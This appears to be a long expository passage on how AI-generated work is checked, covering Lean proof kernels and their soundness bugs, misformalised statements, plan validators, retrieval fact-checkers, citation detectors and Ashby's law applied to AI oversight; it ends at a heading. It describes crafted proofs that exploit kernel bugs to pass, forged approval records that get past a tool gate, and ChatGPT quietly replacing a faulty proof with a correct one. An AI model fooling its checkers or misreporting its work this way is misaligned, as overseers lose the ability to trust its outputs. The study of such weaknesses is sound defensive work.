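In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the hypothesis says that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for the problem needs time 2^(cn). The new algorithms take about

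2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so whatever value c has, the new exponent eventually falls below cn. That refutes the hypothesis.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that the company's model found the core algorithm with no human input. Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean proofs. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first write-up was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The rewrite makes no difference to Lean's kernel, which checks only the formal proof.

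Liu describes how people checked other AI results that year. In July, an Anthropic researcher used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and others verified it within a day in Isabelle, another proof assistant. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days just to read it.

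Formal checking also catches gaps that mathematicians skip over. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example from a well-known proof about algorithms that use random numbers. One step needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. That holds for long inputs but can fail for short ones. If k is 3 and n is 9, for example, the value is about 1.4. People ignore such cases on paper, but Lean requires a separate argument for them.

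This strictness makes formal proofs harder to write. The same proof relies on a fact about computing time that Fortnow calls painfully obvious but that is very complicated to prove formally. A kernel rejects a proof that leaves out such a step, even if the proof is correct. AI is reducing the work involved, however. Between drafting the post and publishing it, Fortnow learned that OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major result in the same area.

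### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel certifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but it cannot test whether that statement means what people intended. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), William Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, identifies this as the main worry. He is less concerned about bugs in Lean than about someone coding a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different one.

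Suppose someone wants a formal proof that there is a prime number between 24 and 28. There isn't one, since 25 is 5 × 5, 26 is 2 × 13 and 27 is 3 × 9. A correct translation of the claim would be:

there is a number n such that 24 < n < 28 **and** n is prime

But suppose the translator writes:

there is a number n such that **if** 24 < n < 28 **then** n is prime

In formal logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The proof can therefore use n = 10, which satisfies the statement because 10 is not between 24 and 28, even though it isn't prime either. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the formal statement is true. The two versions differ by one symbol in Lean's notation.

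A careful reader of the statement can catch this, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Anthropic kept its formal statement for the 3-SAT result in a short file for that reason. Novaknown quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says." Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, read OpenAI's version and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's. The formal version has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. The fraction still shrinks towards 0, so the weaker bound also refutes the hypothesis.

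A correct statement can leave out something that readers would assume. Szeider calculated when OpenAI's algorithm starts to do better than trying every setting. The version that achieves the paper's bound tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the conditions on the list), which is more than any computer could store. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it doesn't imply a faster program for any real problem.

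A short statement also depends on the definitions behind it. Both companies' Lean proofs measured running time on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher using Claude, reported in November that he had largely closed this gap with further machine-checked proofs. According to Novaknown, Toledo cautioned that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

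A formal proof may match the written original even less closely than the formal statement does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a deliberately faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled.

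Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One result in the paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean files needs m + 5, so it proves slightly less. They argue that the Lean files don't certify the written argument, which needs separate review. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than deciding whether a program stops, though this doesn't indicate how often translators make mistakes.

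People also disagreed about whether the Navier–Stokes theorem resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine reported that it did, but Liu writes that it is not the Millennium Problem, because OpenAI's equations include an outside force, which should make the result much easier to prove. A kernel cannot settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about which statement mathematicians wanted proved.

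Checking that a formal statement matches its intended meaning takes knowledge of the subject as well as of Lean. For the 3-SAT result, Anthropic used AI models to compare the Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the same models had reviewed the Lean proof. If those models misread something in the same way, the kernel's check would not reveal the mistake.

Broad AI checkers can at least help with written proofs. Liu describes OSVerify, a system in which one language-model agent looks for errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real. In a paper on number theory, it found an error that three other leading AI systems had missed over twelve rounds of review. It also found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints that its developers tried it on. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose these cases to show what it can do, so we can't tell from them how often it misses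 errors or raises false alarms.

### Bugs in the checker itself

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda accepted the disproof even though it was wrong. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

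Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes how the bug could let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition and implies every other statement. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers say they fixed Lean's bug within an hour of receiving a small example, in an account quoted by forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

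Two checkers with unrelated bugs will rarely both fail on a proof that nobody designed to fool them. But someone who knows about both bugs can build a proof that triggers both, so independence gives much less protection against a deliberate attack.

More bugs soon followed. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) lists three further ways to prove "False", all found by an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted one of these false proofs. Another relied on a bug in the software that runs the kernel, and it worked only on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that handles text. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the fault while using GPT-5.6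 to review code.

All three bugs in the September release required a deliberately constructed input, so they pose little threat to a mathematician checking honest work. They matter more when an AI system writes the proof and gains something if the kernel accepts it. Machine Logic points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs.

These discoveries also bear on whether a narrow overseer is enough, because general AI models helped people find several faults in the kernel, one of the most carefully built narrow checkers in existence. The kernel is more reliable because these broader systems examined it. That doesn't mean they could replace it, since nobody would accept a 17-million-line proof just because a language model approved it.

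### Plans and programs

A *plan validator* uses the kernel's approach to check actions, and it doesn't have to be able to make a plan. It starts with a description of the situation and of what each action requires and changes. If a plan has a robot pick up a block, for example, the validator checks that nothing is on top of the block, updates its description of the situation and moves to the next action. At the end, it checks whether the plan has reached the goal.

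In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues proposed "LLM-Modulo", an arrangement in which a language model proposes plans, such checkers report any faults, and the model tries again until a plan passes. The same year, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Kambhampati compared sound checkers with GPT-4 judging its own answers. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 solved 16% of the problems at the first attempt. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it solved almost none, so it must have discarded correct ones. With a sound checker, it solved nearly 40%. Most of the gain came from trying again until the checker accepted an answer, and detailed feedback added little.

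GPT-4 is now old, and newer models leave fewer errors for such a checker to catch. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested a system that split mathematics problems into parts and checked each part with a symbolic algebra program. In three runs on the same 20 problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. The algebra program had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the language model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem to check. The sample was very small, and the problems were too easy to show how much the checker could help on harder ones.

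A validator is also limited by its description of the world. If the description of a delivery route leaves out that a bridge is closed, the validator will accept a plan that crosses it.

Software tests need even less description. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The test is usually reliable for that input, but a program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. All 27 student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed 200 random tests, yet 21 of them failed at least once in a million further tests.

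Checkers that examine the program's text can catch some of what tests miss. In Yin's coding experiment, a type checker, which looks for mix-ups between kinds of data such as text and numbers, flagged an error the tests had missed. The language model then fixed it in one attempt. The type checker is as narrow as the tests, but it covers different errors.

A language model can read a program without running it, so it might notice faults that no test triggers. Chip designers write hardware as code and simulate it on test inputs before manufacture. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of such designs and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Its main test set began with 120 designs, each in a correct version and a faulty one. Some faults came from engineers and others from language models that had tried to write the design.

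The researchers kept a pair only if the correct version passed its simulated tests and the faulty one failed them. Every bug in the benchmark was therefore one that tests could catch, so the low miss rate doesn't show how well language models find bugs that tests miss. The researchers also found that half of all the missed bugs came from six pairs, which they set aside as artefacts of the benchmark.

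### Confirming answers and finding them all

Tests can confirm that a program has a fault, but passing them doesn't show that it has none. Yin describes the same difficulty with answers to mathematics problems. One problem asked for every value of *a* that gave a certain function a maximum of 3. The correct values were 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2, found that it worked and accepted the answer. It couldn't detect that 0 was missing because it tested only the values the system proposed.

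The equation x² = 2x shows how this happens. Substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, so 2 is a solution. Substituting 0 gives 0 = 0, so 0 is a solution too, but a checker that receives only "x = 2" never tries it. Write P(x) for "x solves the problem" and C for the set of proposed answers. Yin separates two guarantees:

correctness: every x in C satisfies P(x)

completeness: every x that satisfies P(x) is in C

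Substitution shows only that the solutions found are correct. Trying more values may turn up a missed solution, but it can't show that none is left unless there are only finitely many values to try.

A different check can establish completeness for this equation. Rewriting it as x(x − 2) = 0 shows that 0 and 2 are the only solutions, because a product is zero only when one of its factors is. A program can then compare the proposed answer with {0, 2} and reject "x = 2" as incomplete. A kernel can also establish completeness by checking a proof that x² = 2x *if and only if* x is 0 or 2. But if the formal statement says only that 2 is a solution, the kernel will accept the incomplete answer. A proof checker therefore guards against missed answers only if whoever writes the statement requires all the solutions.

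Security rules have similar gaps. Yin discusses a gate that lets an AI agent use a tool only when the record shows that the user approved. When the records were genuine, the gate blocked every unauthorised action in tests. Once attackers could forge 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The gate applied its rule correctly each time, but the rule didn't cover forged approvals.

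### What no checker can decide about programs

Some gaps remain however carefully people write the rules. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Turing's result that no algorithm can tell whether every program eventually stops. Take the property "returns double its input", and suppose that a perfect checker for it existed. It would also solve Turing's problem:

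1. Take any program P, and write a new program Q that first runs P, ignores the result, and then returns double its own input.
2. If P stops, Q goes on to double its input, so Q has the property.
3. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything, so it doesn't have the property.
4. The checker's verdict on Q therefore reveals whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

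The same method works for other properties, including many that matter for safety, such as never sending a password to a stranger.

The theorem assumes that the checker receives only the program and must reach a correct verdict by itself. An overseer can instead demand evidence from the producer, as in the example of the two primes, and reject any program without a valid proof that it has the property. An algorithm can always finish checking a given proof, as the kernel does.

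Requiring a proof avoids Rice's theorem only in part, because some correct programs have no proof. Suppose every program had either a proof that it doubles its input or a proof that it doesn't. A computer could then search all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one or the other. It would be a perfect checker, which the theorem rules out. An overseer that insists on proofs never accepts a faulty program, provided its kernel is sound and the specification is right, but it must sometimes reject a correct one. In practice, a capable producer can often avoid rejection by choosing a program that is easy to prove correct.

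Proofs also require a property that someone can state formally. Yin points out that claims about the world, such as diagnoses, don't qualify because their truth depends on facts outside any formal system. A symbolic checker can still apply a formal rule to part of the problem. Yin checked a language model's diagnoses of fictional patients against the Alvarado score, which doctors use to assess suspected appendicitis from eight findings. In one case, so much information was missing that the score could have been anywhere from 3 to 8, and the checker did not support the model's confident diagnosis.

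That verdict is useful, and the checker needed very little medical knowledge to reach it. But the rule covers only appendicitis, and it assumes the recorded findings are correct. If a nurse wrote down the wrong temperature, the checker would still use it to calculate a score.

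## Retrieval checkers and the limits of what they cover

A symbolic checker applies its rule to whatever facts it receives, so it can't detect that a nurse wrote down the wrong temperature. A *retrieval checker* tests the facts themselves by searching for documents about a statement and judging whether they support it. The citation lookup is a simple example. More ambitious checkers are designed to check every factual statement in a text, on any subject.

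### How the pipeline works

Most of these systems follow the same steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that each state one fact.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. A search program looks for passages about the claim in an encyclopaedia, a database or the web.
4. A language model reads the claim and the passages and judges whether they support it.
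5. A program combines the verdicts, for example by calculating the share of claims that the evidence supports.

Only the last step is nearly always mechanical. Searching can be mechanical too, since a keyword search ranks passages by a fixed formula based on the words they share with the claim. But many systems also use one learned model to find passages with a similar meaning and another to rank them by relevance. Splitting, rewriting and judging all need a model that understands ordinary language on whatever subject comes up. A general retrieval checker is therefore narrow only in what it checks about each claim.

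There is no single right way to split a text into claims. *Molecular Facts*, a 2024 paper on rewriting claims, cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran the same method twice on the same texts and got identical lists of claims less than half the time.

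Rewriting can turn a true statement into a false one. Suppose an article about banking reports that John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim leaves out banking, a search may find that he opposes regulations in healthcare, and the checker will reject the claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses a similar example and points out that the missing context may become apparent only after the search.

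### A paragraph with four faults

Suppose a language model writes this about an imaginary migraine drug:

> Regulators approved Pelsorin in 2016. In its largest trial, patients had 40% fewer migraines (Hartmann and Osei, 2019). People who take Pelsorin also miss less work than other migraine patients. So the drug helps people keep their jobs.

Regulators actually approved it in 2018. The trial did find 40% fewer migraines, but Hartmann and Osei never wrote about it. The paragraph leaves out the trial's finding that one patient in twenty developed liver damage. The statement about missed work is true, but people with secure, well-paid jobs may simply be more able to afford the drug.

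| Fault | What the checker receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| False date | "Regulators approved Pelsorin in 2016" | Caught, if the search finds the approval notice |
| Invented citation | A reference to Hartmann and Osei | Caught by a separate lookup, but otherwise likely to pass because the 40% figure is true |
| Omitted liver damage | Nothing | Missed |
| Bad inference | "Pelsorin helps people keep their jobs" | No clear verdict if no source discusses it, and accepted if a website makes the same mistake |

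The checker might even find the report of the liver damage while confirming the 40% figure. It would still accept the claim, because the report supports it.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used this kind of pipeline to measure the accuracy of language models. They asked three systems for biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

FActScore of a biography = claims that Wikipedia supports / all claims

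Each system's average leaves out cases where it declined to answer. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. People made these judgements, which cost about $4 per biography. When two people judged the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system had written the biography.

The researchers then automated the process. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human scores, but that didn't make them equally good at judging single claims. For ChatGPT's biographies, the version with the most accurate average (58.7%) was worse at picking out unsupported claims than a version whose average was almost seven points too high. The first version's average was accurate because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. Errors that cancel out are acceptable when comparing models, but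 an overseer has to find the particular claim that is wrong.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 wrong verdicts from a version built on ChatGPT. In 70% of them, the passages it had retrieved contained no direct evidence either way. For instance, a checker may have to read a whole page rather than a few extracts to establish that an actor did not appear in a film.

SAFE, from 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague claims and removes irrelevant ones. The same work introduced a score that also rewards answers for containing enough facts. If an answer makes T claims, S of them supported, and a good answer should contain K supported claims, then:

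precision = S / T

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.75. If K is 60, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.6.

A later system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a search could verify. Two members of Amatya's team judged 300 of its claims by hand. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, while the two agreed with each other on 78%. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

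### Small checkers and current systems

Developers have also trained small models to do only the fourth step, judging whether a document supports a claim. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists models' balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a widely used test. Granite Guardian 3.3, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.5%. A general Llama model of the same size scored 70.3%, and Qwen3-32B, a general model four times as large, scored 77.6%.

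Small checkers are also cheap. *FaithLens* (2025) puts the cost of its own 8-billion-parameter checker at $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. It also reports that 9.1% of the examples in the original test data were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled, so a difference of a point or two between checkers means little.

Training a checker for a particular field doesn't guarantee good results there. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter checker adapted to finance. The adaptation raised its accuracy on Fin-Fact, a set of financial claims, from 58.6% to only 62.6%. Letting a small model reason before it answers may help more. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter checker by 20.6 percentage points.

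These tests supply the evidence, but a working system has to find it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured errors in finding evidence separately from errors in judging claims. They ran 293 claims through a system built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The system first searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had already selected. It retrieved all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but it judged only 81%, 74% and 65% of the claims in the three test sets correctly.

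Some of the remaining errors came from the language model. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read the right passage and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. This contradiction triggered a rule that changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

Other errors came from the rules. One rule, meant to make the system more careful, looked for words such as "said" and "declared" and, when it found one, asked the model to confirm who had made the statement. It couldn't reliably recognise sentences that reported a statement. For example, the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because "states" can also be a verb. The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct.

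When the system had to search full collections, including all of Wikipedia, its accuracy fell to 62%, 57% and 36%. Letting it search repeatedly did not restore the lost accuracy, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The lowest of those scores was on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reached 76.4% on the same set with a general 4-billion-parameter model that searched the live web, beating earlier systems built on much larger models. However, in the sample that Pavlíček and colleagues used, a program that called every claim false would have scored 66%.

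### Catching invented citations

Checking whether a publication exists should be much easier than checking a claim about the world. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 33 were faulty. Some cited publications that did not exist, and others got details such as the authors wrong.

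| Tool | Faulty references flagged, out of 33 | Correct references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

RefChecker, which uses a language model to search further when a reference looks suspicious, caught almost every fault but also flagged half of the correct references. HalluCiteChecker (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) is much narrower and is designed to run on an ordinary laptop with no internet connection. It raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the faults. Many of the tools' mistakes came from misreading references in a PDF, before any lookup. The sample is small, and one document contained 26 of the 33 faults.

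False alarms matter even more in ordinary publications, where invented references are rare. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* that verified about 97 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or one in 24,000. At HalluCiteChecker's false alarm rate, an editor would face almost 7,000 false alarms for each fabricated reference. The auditors avoided this by applying several filters and checking the remaining cases by hand.

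The audit also found that fabricated references are becoming more common, appearing in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from early 2026. AI may not have produced all of them. Automated and manual checks catch such references, though sometimes late. The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted.

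Courts have a similar problem, as Charlotin's database shows, and it persists with newer models. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early models were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to look up.

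Liu and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.8 to an updated version of their checking test. Its flags were correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 40.8% for GPT-5, but it found fewer of the faults (62.8% against 84.4%). The test also turned up more than ten genuine mistakes that lawyers had made before such models existed, including a brief that cited volume 216 of a law reporter instead of volume 276.

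A program can also judge a citation by its appearance, without looking it up. In a simulation posted in July 2026, a program gave each citation 100 points and subtracted some for an old source, a suspicious web domain or wording typical of conspiracy theories. In the first run, it accepted all 100 genuine citations. The second run used a random sample from a mixed list, with about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones. The program rejected 19, all fabricated, so its precision was 1.00 and its recall was 19/52, or 0.37.

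This program's rejections were well founded, but 33 of the 81 citations it accepted, or 41%, were fabricated. The simulation's author warns that the test was artificial. The fabricated entries were handmade and differed in age from the genuine ones, and the rules targeted obvious misinformation. Fabricated health claims without obvious signs of misinformation often passed.

### Why missing evidence is not disproof

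The simulation study recommends a third verdict, "unresolved", for citations that a checker can neither confirm nor reject. A program with only two verdicts must either accept or reject them. The simulated program accepted them, while a strict lookup rejects everything it can't find.

A failed lookup is stronger evidence that a citation is invented when the database is more complete. Suppose a batch contains 900 genuine citations and 100 invented ones. If the database holds 99% of genuine cases, a lookup fails to find 9 genuine citations and all 100 invented ones, so 8% of the missing citations are genuine. If it holds 90%, then 90 of the 190 missing citations, or 47%, are genuine. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for the citations in their collection of real briefs and could not find about 10% of them, so the second case is closer to practice.

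GPT-5 often looked elsewhere for genuine citations that CourtListener lacked, and in the updated test it left 33 of 132 undecided. Canada has a free database that holds nearly all court decisions since 2001, so a failed search there is much better evidence that a case doesn't exist.

The same reasoning applies to facts. In the FActScore study, annotators marked as unsupported a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. That is fairly good evidence against the claim, since such pages usually list an actor's films. Annotators gave the same label to a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, but his page could easily leave that out even if it were true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found that three were true.

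*LLMpedia* (2026) describes a checker with an explicit rule for separating claims the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't address. If the evidence shows that a company began in 1920, the checker must refute a claim that it began in 1850. If the evidence gives no date, the verdict must be "insufficient". Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) make a similar distinction for references, which they label as existing, unresolved or fabricated.

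Language models often fail to use the third verdict, "not enough information", when they should. In one of Pavlíček and colleagues' Wikipedia test sets, annotators had found too little evidence for 34 claims. The system recognised 24 of these when it searched the small collection, which often contained nothing on the subject, but only 6 when it searched all of Wikipedia. There it found pages on the subject and usually gave a definite verdict, even though the pages didn't settle the claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that models usually answered "not enough information" for fewer than 10% of political claims and often failed to do so when the search had missed the relevant article.

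Letting a model decline to answer can matter more than which model is chosen. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six models on scientific claims. They found that accuracy differed only modestly between models, but that letting the models abstain was important for controlling errors.

Still, somebody has to deal with the unresolved claims. Publishing them all has the same effect as accepting them, while blocking them all loses the true ones. The third verdict is most useful when a person or another checker has time to investigate, so a system that marks most claims as unresolved may not save much work.

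### Wrong sources, old sources and new findings

A retrieval checker compares a claim with a source, so it can accept a false claim if the source is wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page that credited a film producer with several awards for one film, although a table on the same page listed only one award. A checker using that page could have accepted the same mistake from an AI system.

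The choice of source can change the results greatly. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. Ranking sources by reliability helps somewhat. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes a checker that labels its evidence on a five-level scale, with running code at the top, academic papers next, and the model's own memory at the bottom.

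A reliable source can also be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers correctly from memory but changes to a wrong answer after reading a retrieved document that is genuine but no longer applies. Models that confirm both old and new facts have trouble noticing this error. A program can easily compare the dates of two documents, but it takes some understanding to tell whether the newer one replaces the older. For example, a new tax guide may cancel last year's rates while leaving a ten-year-old court ruling in force.

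A retrieval checker is least useful when an AI system produces something new, because it has only what other people have already written. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that scientific knowledge keeps changing, so checkers need evidence that reflects the latest consensus. But the first report of a drug's side effect has no earlier report to support it, and older papers may describe the drug as safe. A proof kernel, by contrast, can accept a new theorem because the proof is all the evidence it needs.

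### Omissions and bad inferences

Checking each claim separately can't reveal what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Its statements are accurate, but it says she was removed from the line of succession without explaining how she returned to it and became queen.

A score based only on precision, the share of claims that are supported, can reward omissions. Amatya and colleagues trained one model by a method that encouraged very short answers. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model, yet it had the highest precision of the six models they compared.

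SAFE's score discourages this by requiring a certain number of facts, but any facts will do. An answer about Pelsorin could mention the colour of the tablets instead of the liver damage and keep the same score. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a better test, in which a system gathers documents about the question, lists the facts that a good answer should include, and checks how many of them appear. This could catch the missing liver damage, but only if the system retrieved the trial report and recognised that the damage was important. Those judgements require medical knowledge for this question and knowledge of other fields for other questions. The symbolic algebra checker that missed one of two solutions had a similar problem with completeness, but in that case mathematics defined what a complete answer was.

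True statements can also mislead through their order. Suppose a company's director resigned in March and an investigation began in June. A text that mentions the investigation first can suggest that it caused the resignation, although both events are real. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests checkers on such texts, made by shuffling true events. A checker that splits a text into separate claims may discard the order that makes it misleading.

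Splitting also hides bad inferences, because it separates a conclusion from the reasons for it. In the Pelsorin example, the checker receives "the drug helps people keep their jobs" as one more claim to look up. To find the error, it would have to keep that claim together with the premise about missed work and check whether the claim follows from the premise.

Some correct verdicts also depend on inference. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their system left some claims unresolved because it didn't take a simple step, such as dividing two numbers in the evidence to check a percentage. A program could do the division once somebody had identified the numbers. The Pelsorin inference is harder, because the checker would have to think of another reason why people who take the drug miss less work. A database lookup can't supply that reason unless somebody has already written it down.

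## What happens when narrow checks are combined

A date lookup and a citation lookup would together catch two of the four faults in the paragraph about Pelsorin. A third program that compared the paragraph with a list of known side effects might catch the omission of liver damage. An organisation could keep adding narrow checkers and hope to end up with a broad overseer. Some writers think two theorems from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, show that an overseer needs at least as much variety as the system it oversees. This is nearly the opposite of Yeomans's conclusion.

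### The law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, set out the first theorem in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He describes a game on a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes small, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature whatever the weather. If no column contains the same outcome twice, then:

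number of different outcomes ≥ number of rows / number of columns

With nine disturbances and three responses, there will be at least three different outcomes. Each response can produce a particular outcome for only one disturbance, so three responses can produce it for at most three of the nine. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer whose subjects need twenty different combinations of exposure and distance, so the camera must have at least twenty settings.

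*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the law to AI agents, arguing that overseers' responses must be as varied as the behaviour they regulate. Agents' behaviour multiplies as companies add agents and tools, while people's capacity stays the same, so it concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a single audit can't regulate agents that keep producing new behaviour, and presents this as an application of the law rather than a proof.

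The law applies only if no column repeats an outcome. An overseer that repairs errors roughly meets this condition, because the correction that fixes a false date does nothing for a wrong dose. An overseer that withholds bad answers violates it, because nobody receives the answer, whatever was wrong with it, so one column contains the same outcome in every row. Ashby also covers such cases. If each outcome appears k times in a column, the minimum falls to rows / (k × columns). With 1,000 rows and a response that has the same result in all of them, k is 1,000 and one response is enough.

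Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell blocks all kinds of blows without distinguishing them, with a fencer without armour, who has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. An overseer that rejects everything it doesn't recognise is like the tortoise. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and the overseer releases only the 200 correct ones it can confirm. It stops all 100 errors but also withholds 700 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 78%.

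The overseer would still need only two responses, "accept" and "reject", to release the other 700 as well. It would need more knowledge to choose between those responses, but the law doesn't measure that knowledge. A verdict carries at most one bit of information, whether the answer is about tax or chemistry. The law can therefore show that an overseer has too few responses, but not that it covers too few subjects.

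Others have doubted that the law is general. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids many kinds of poison with just two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology". Ashby would have accepted part of that, since he wrote that the law concerns the possible arrangements of a table and does not depend on experiment. Anyone who uses the law to argue about AI first has to show that oversight can be described by such a table.

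### The good regulator theorem

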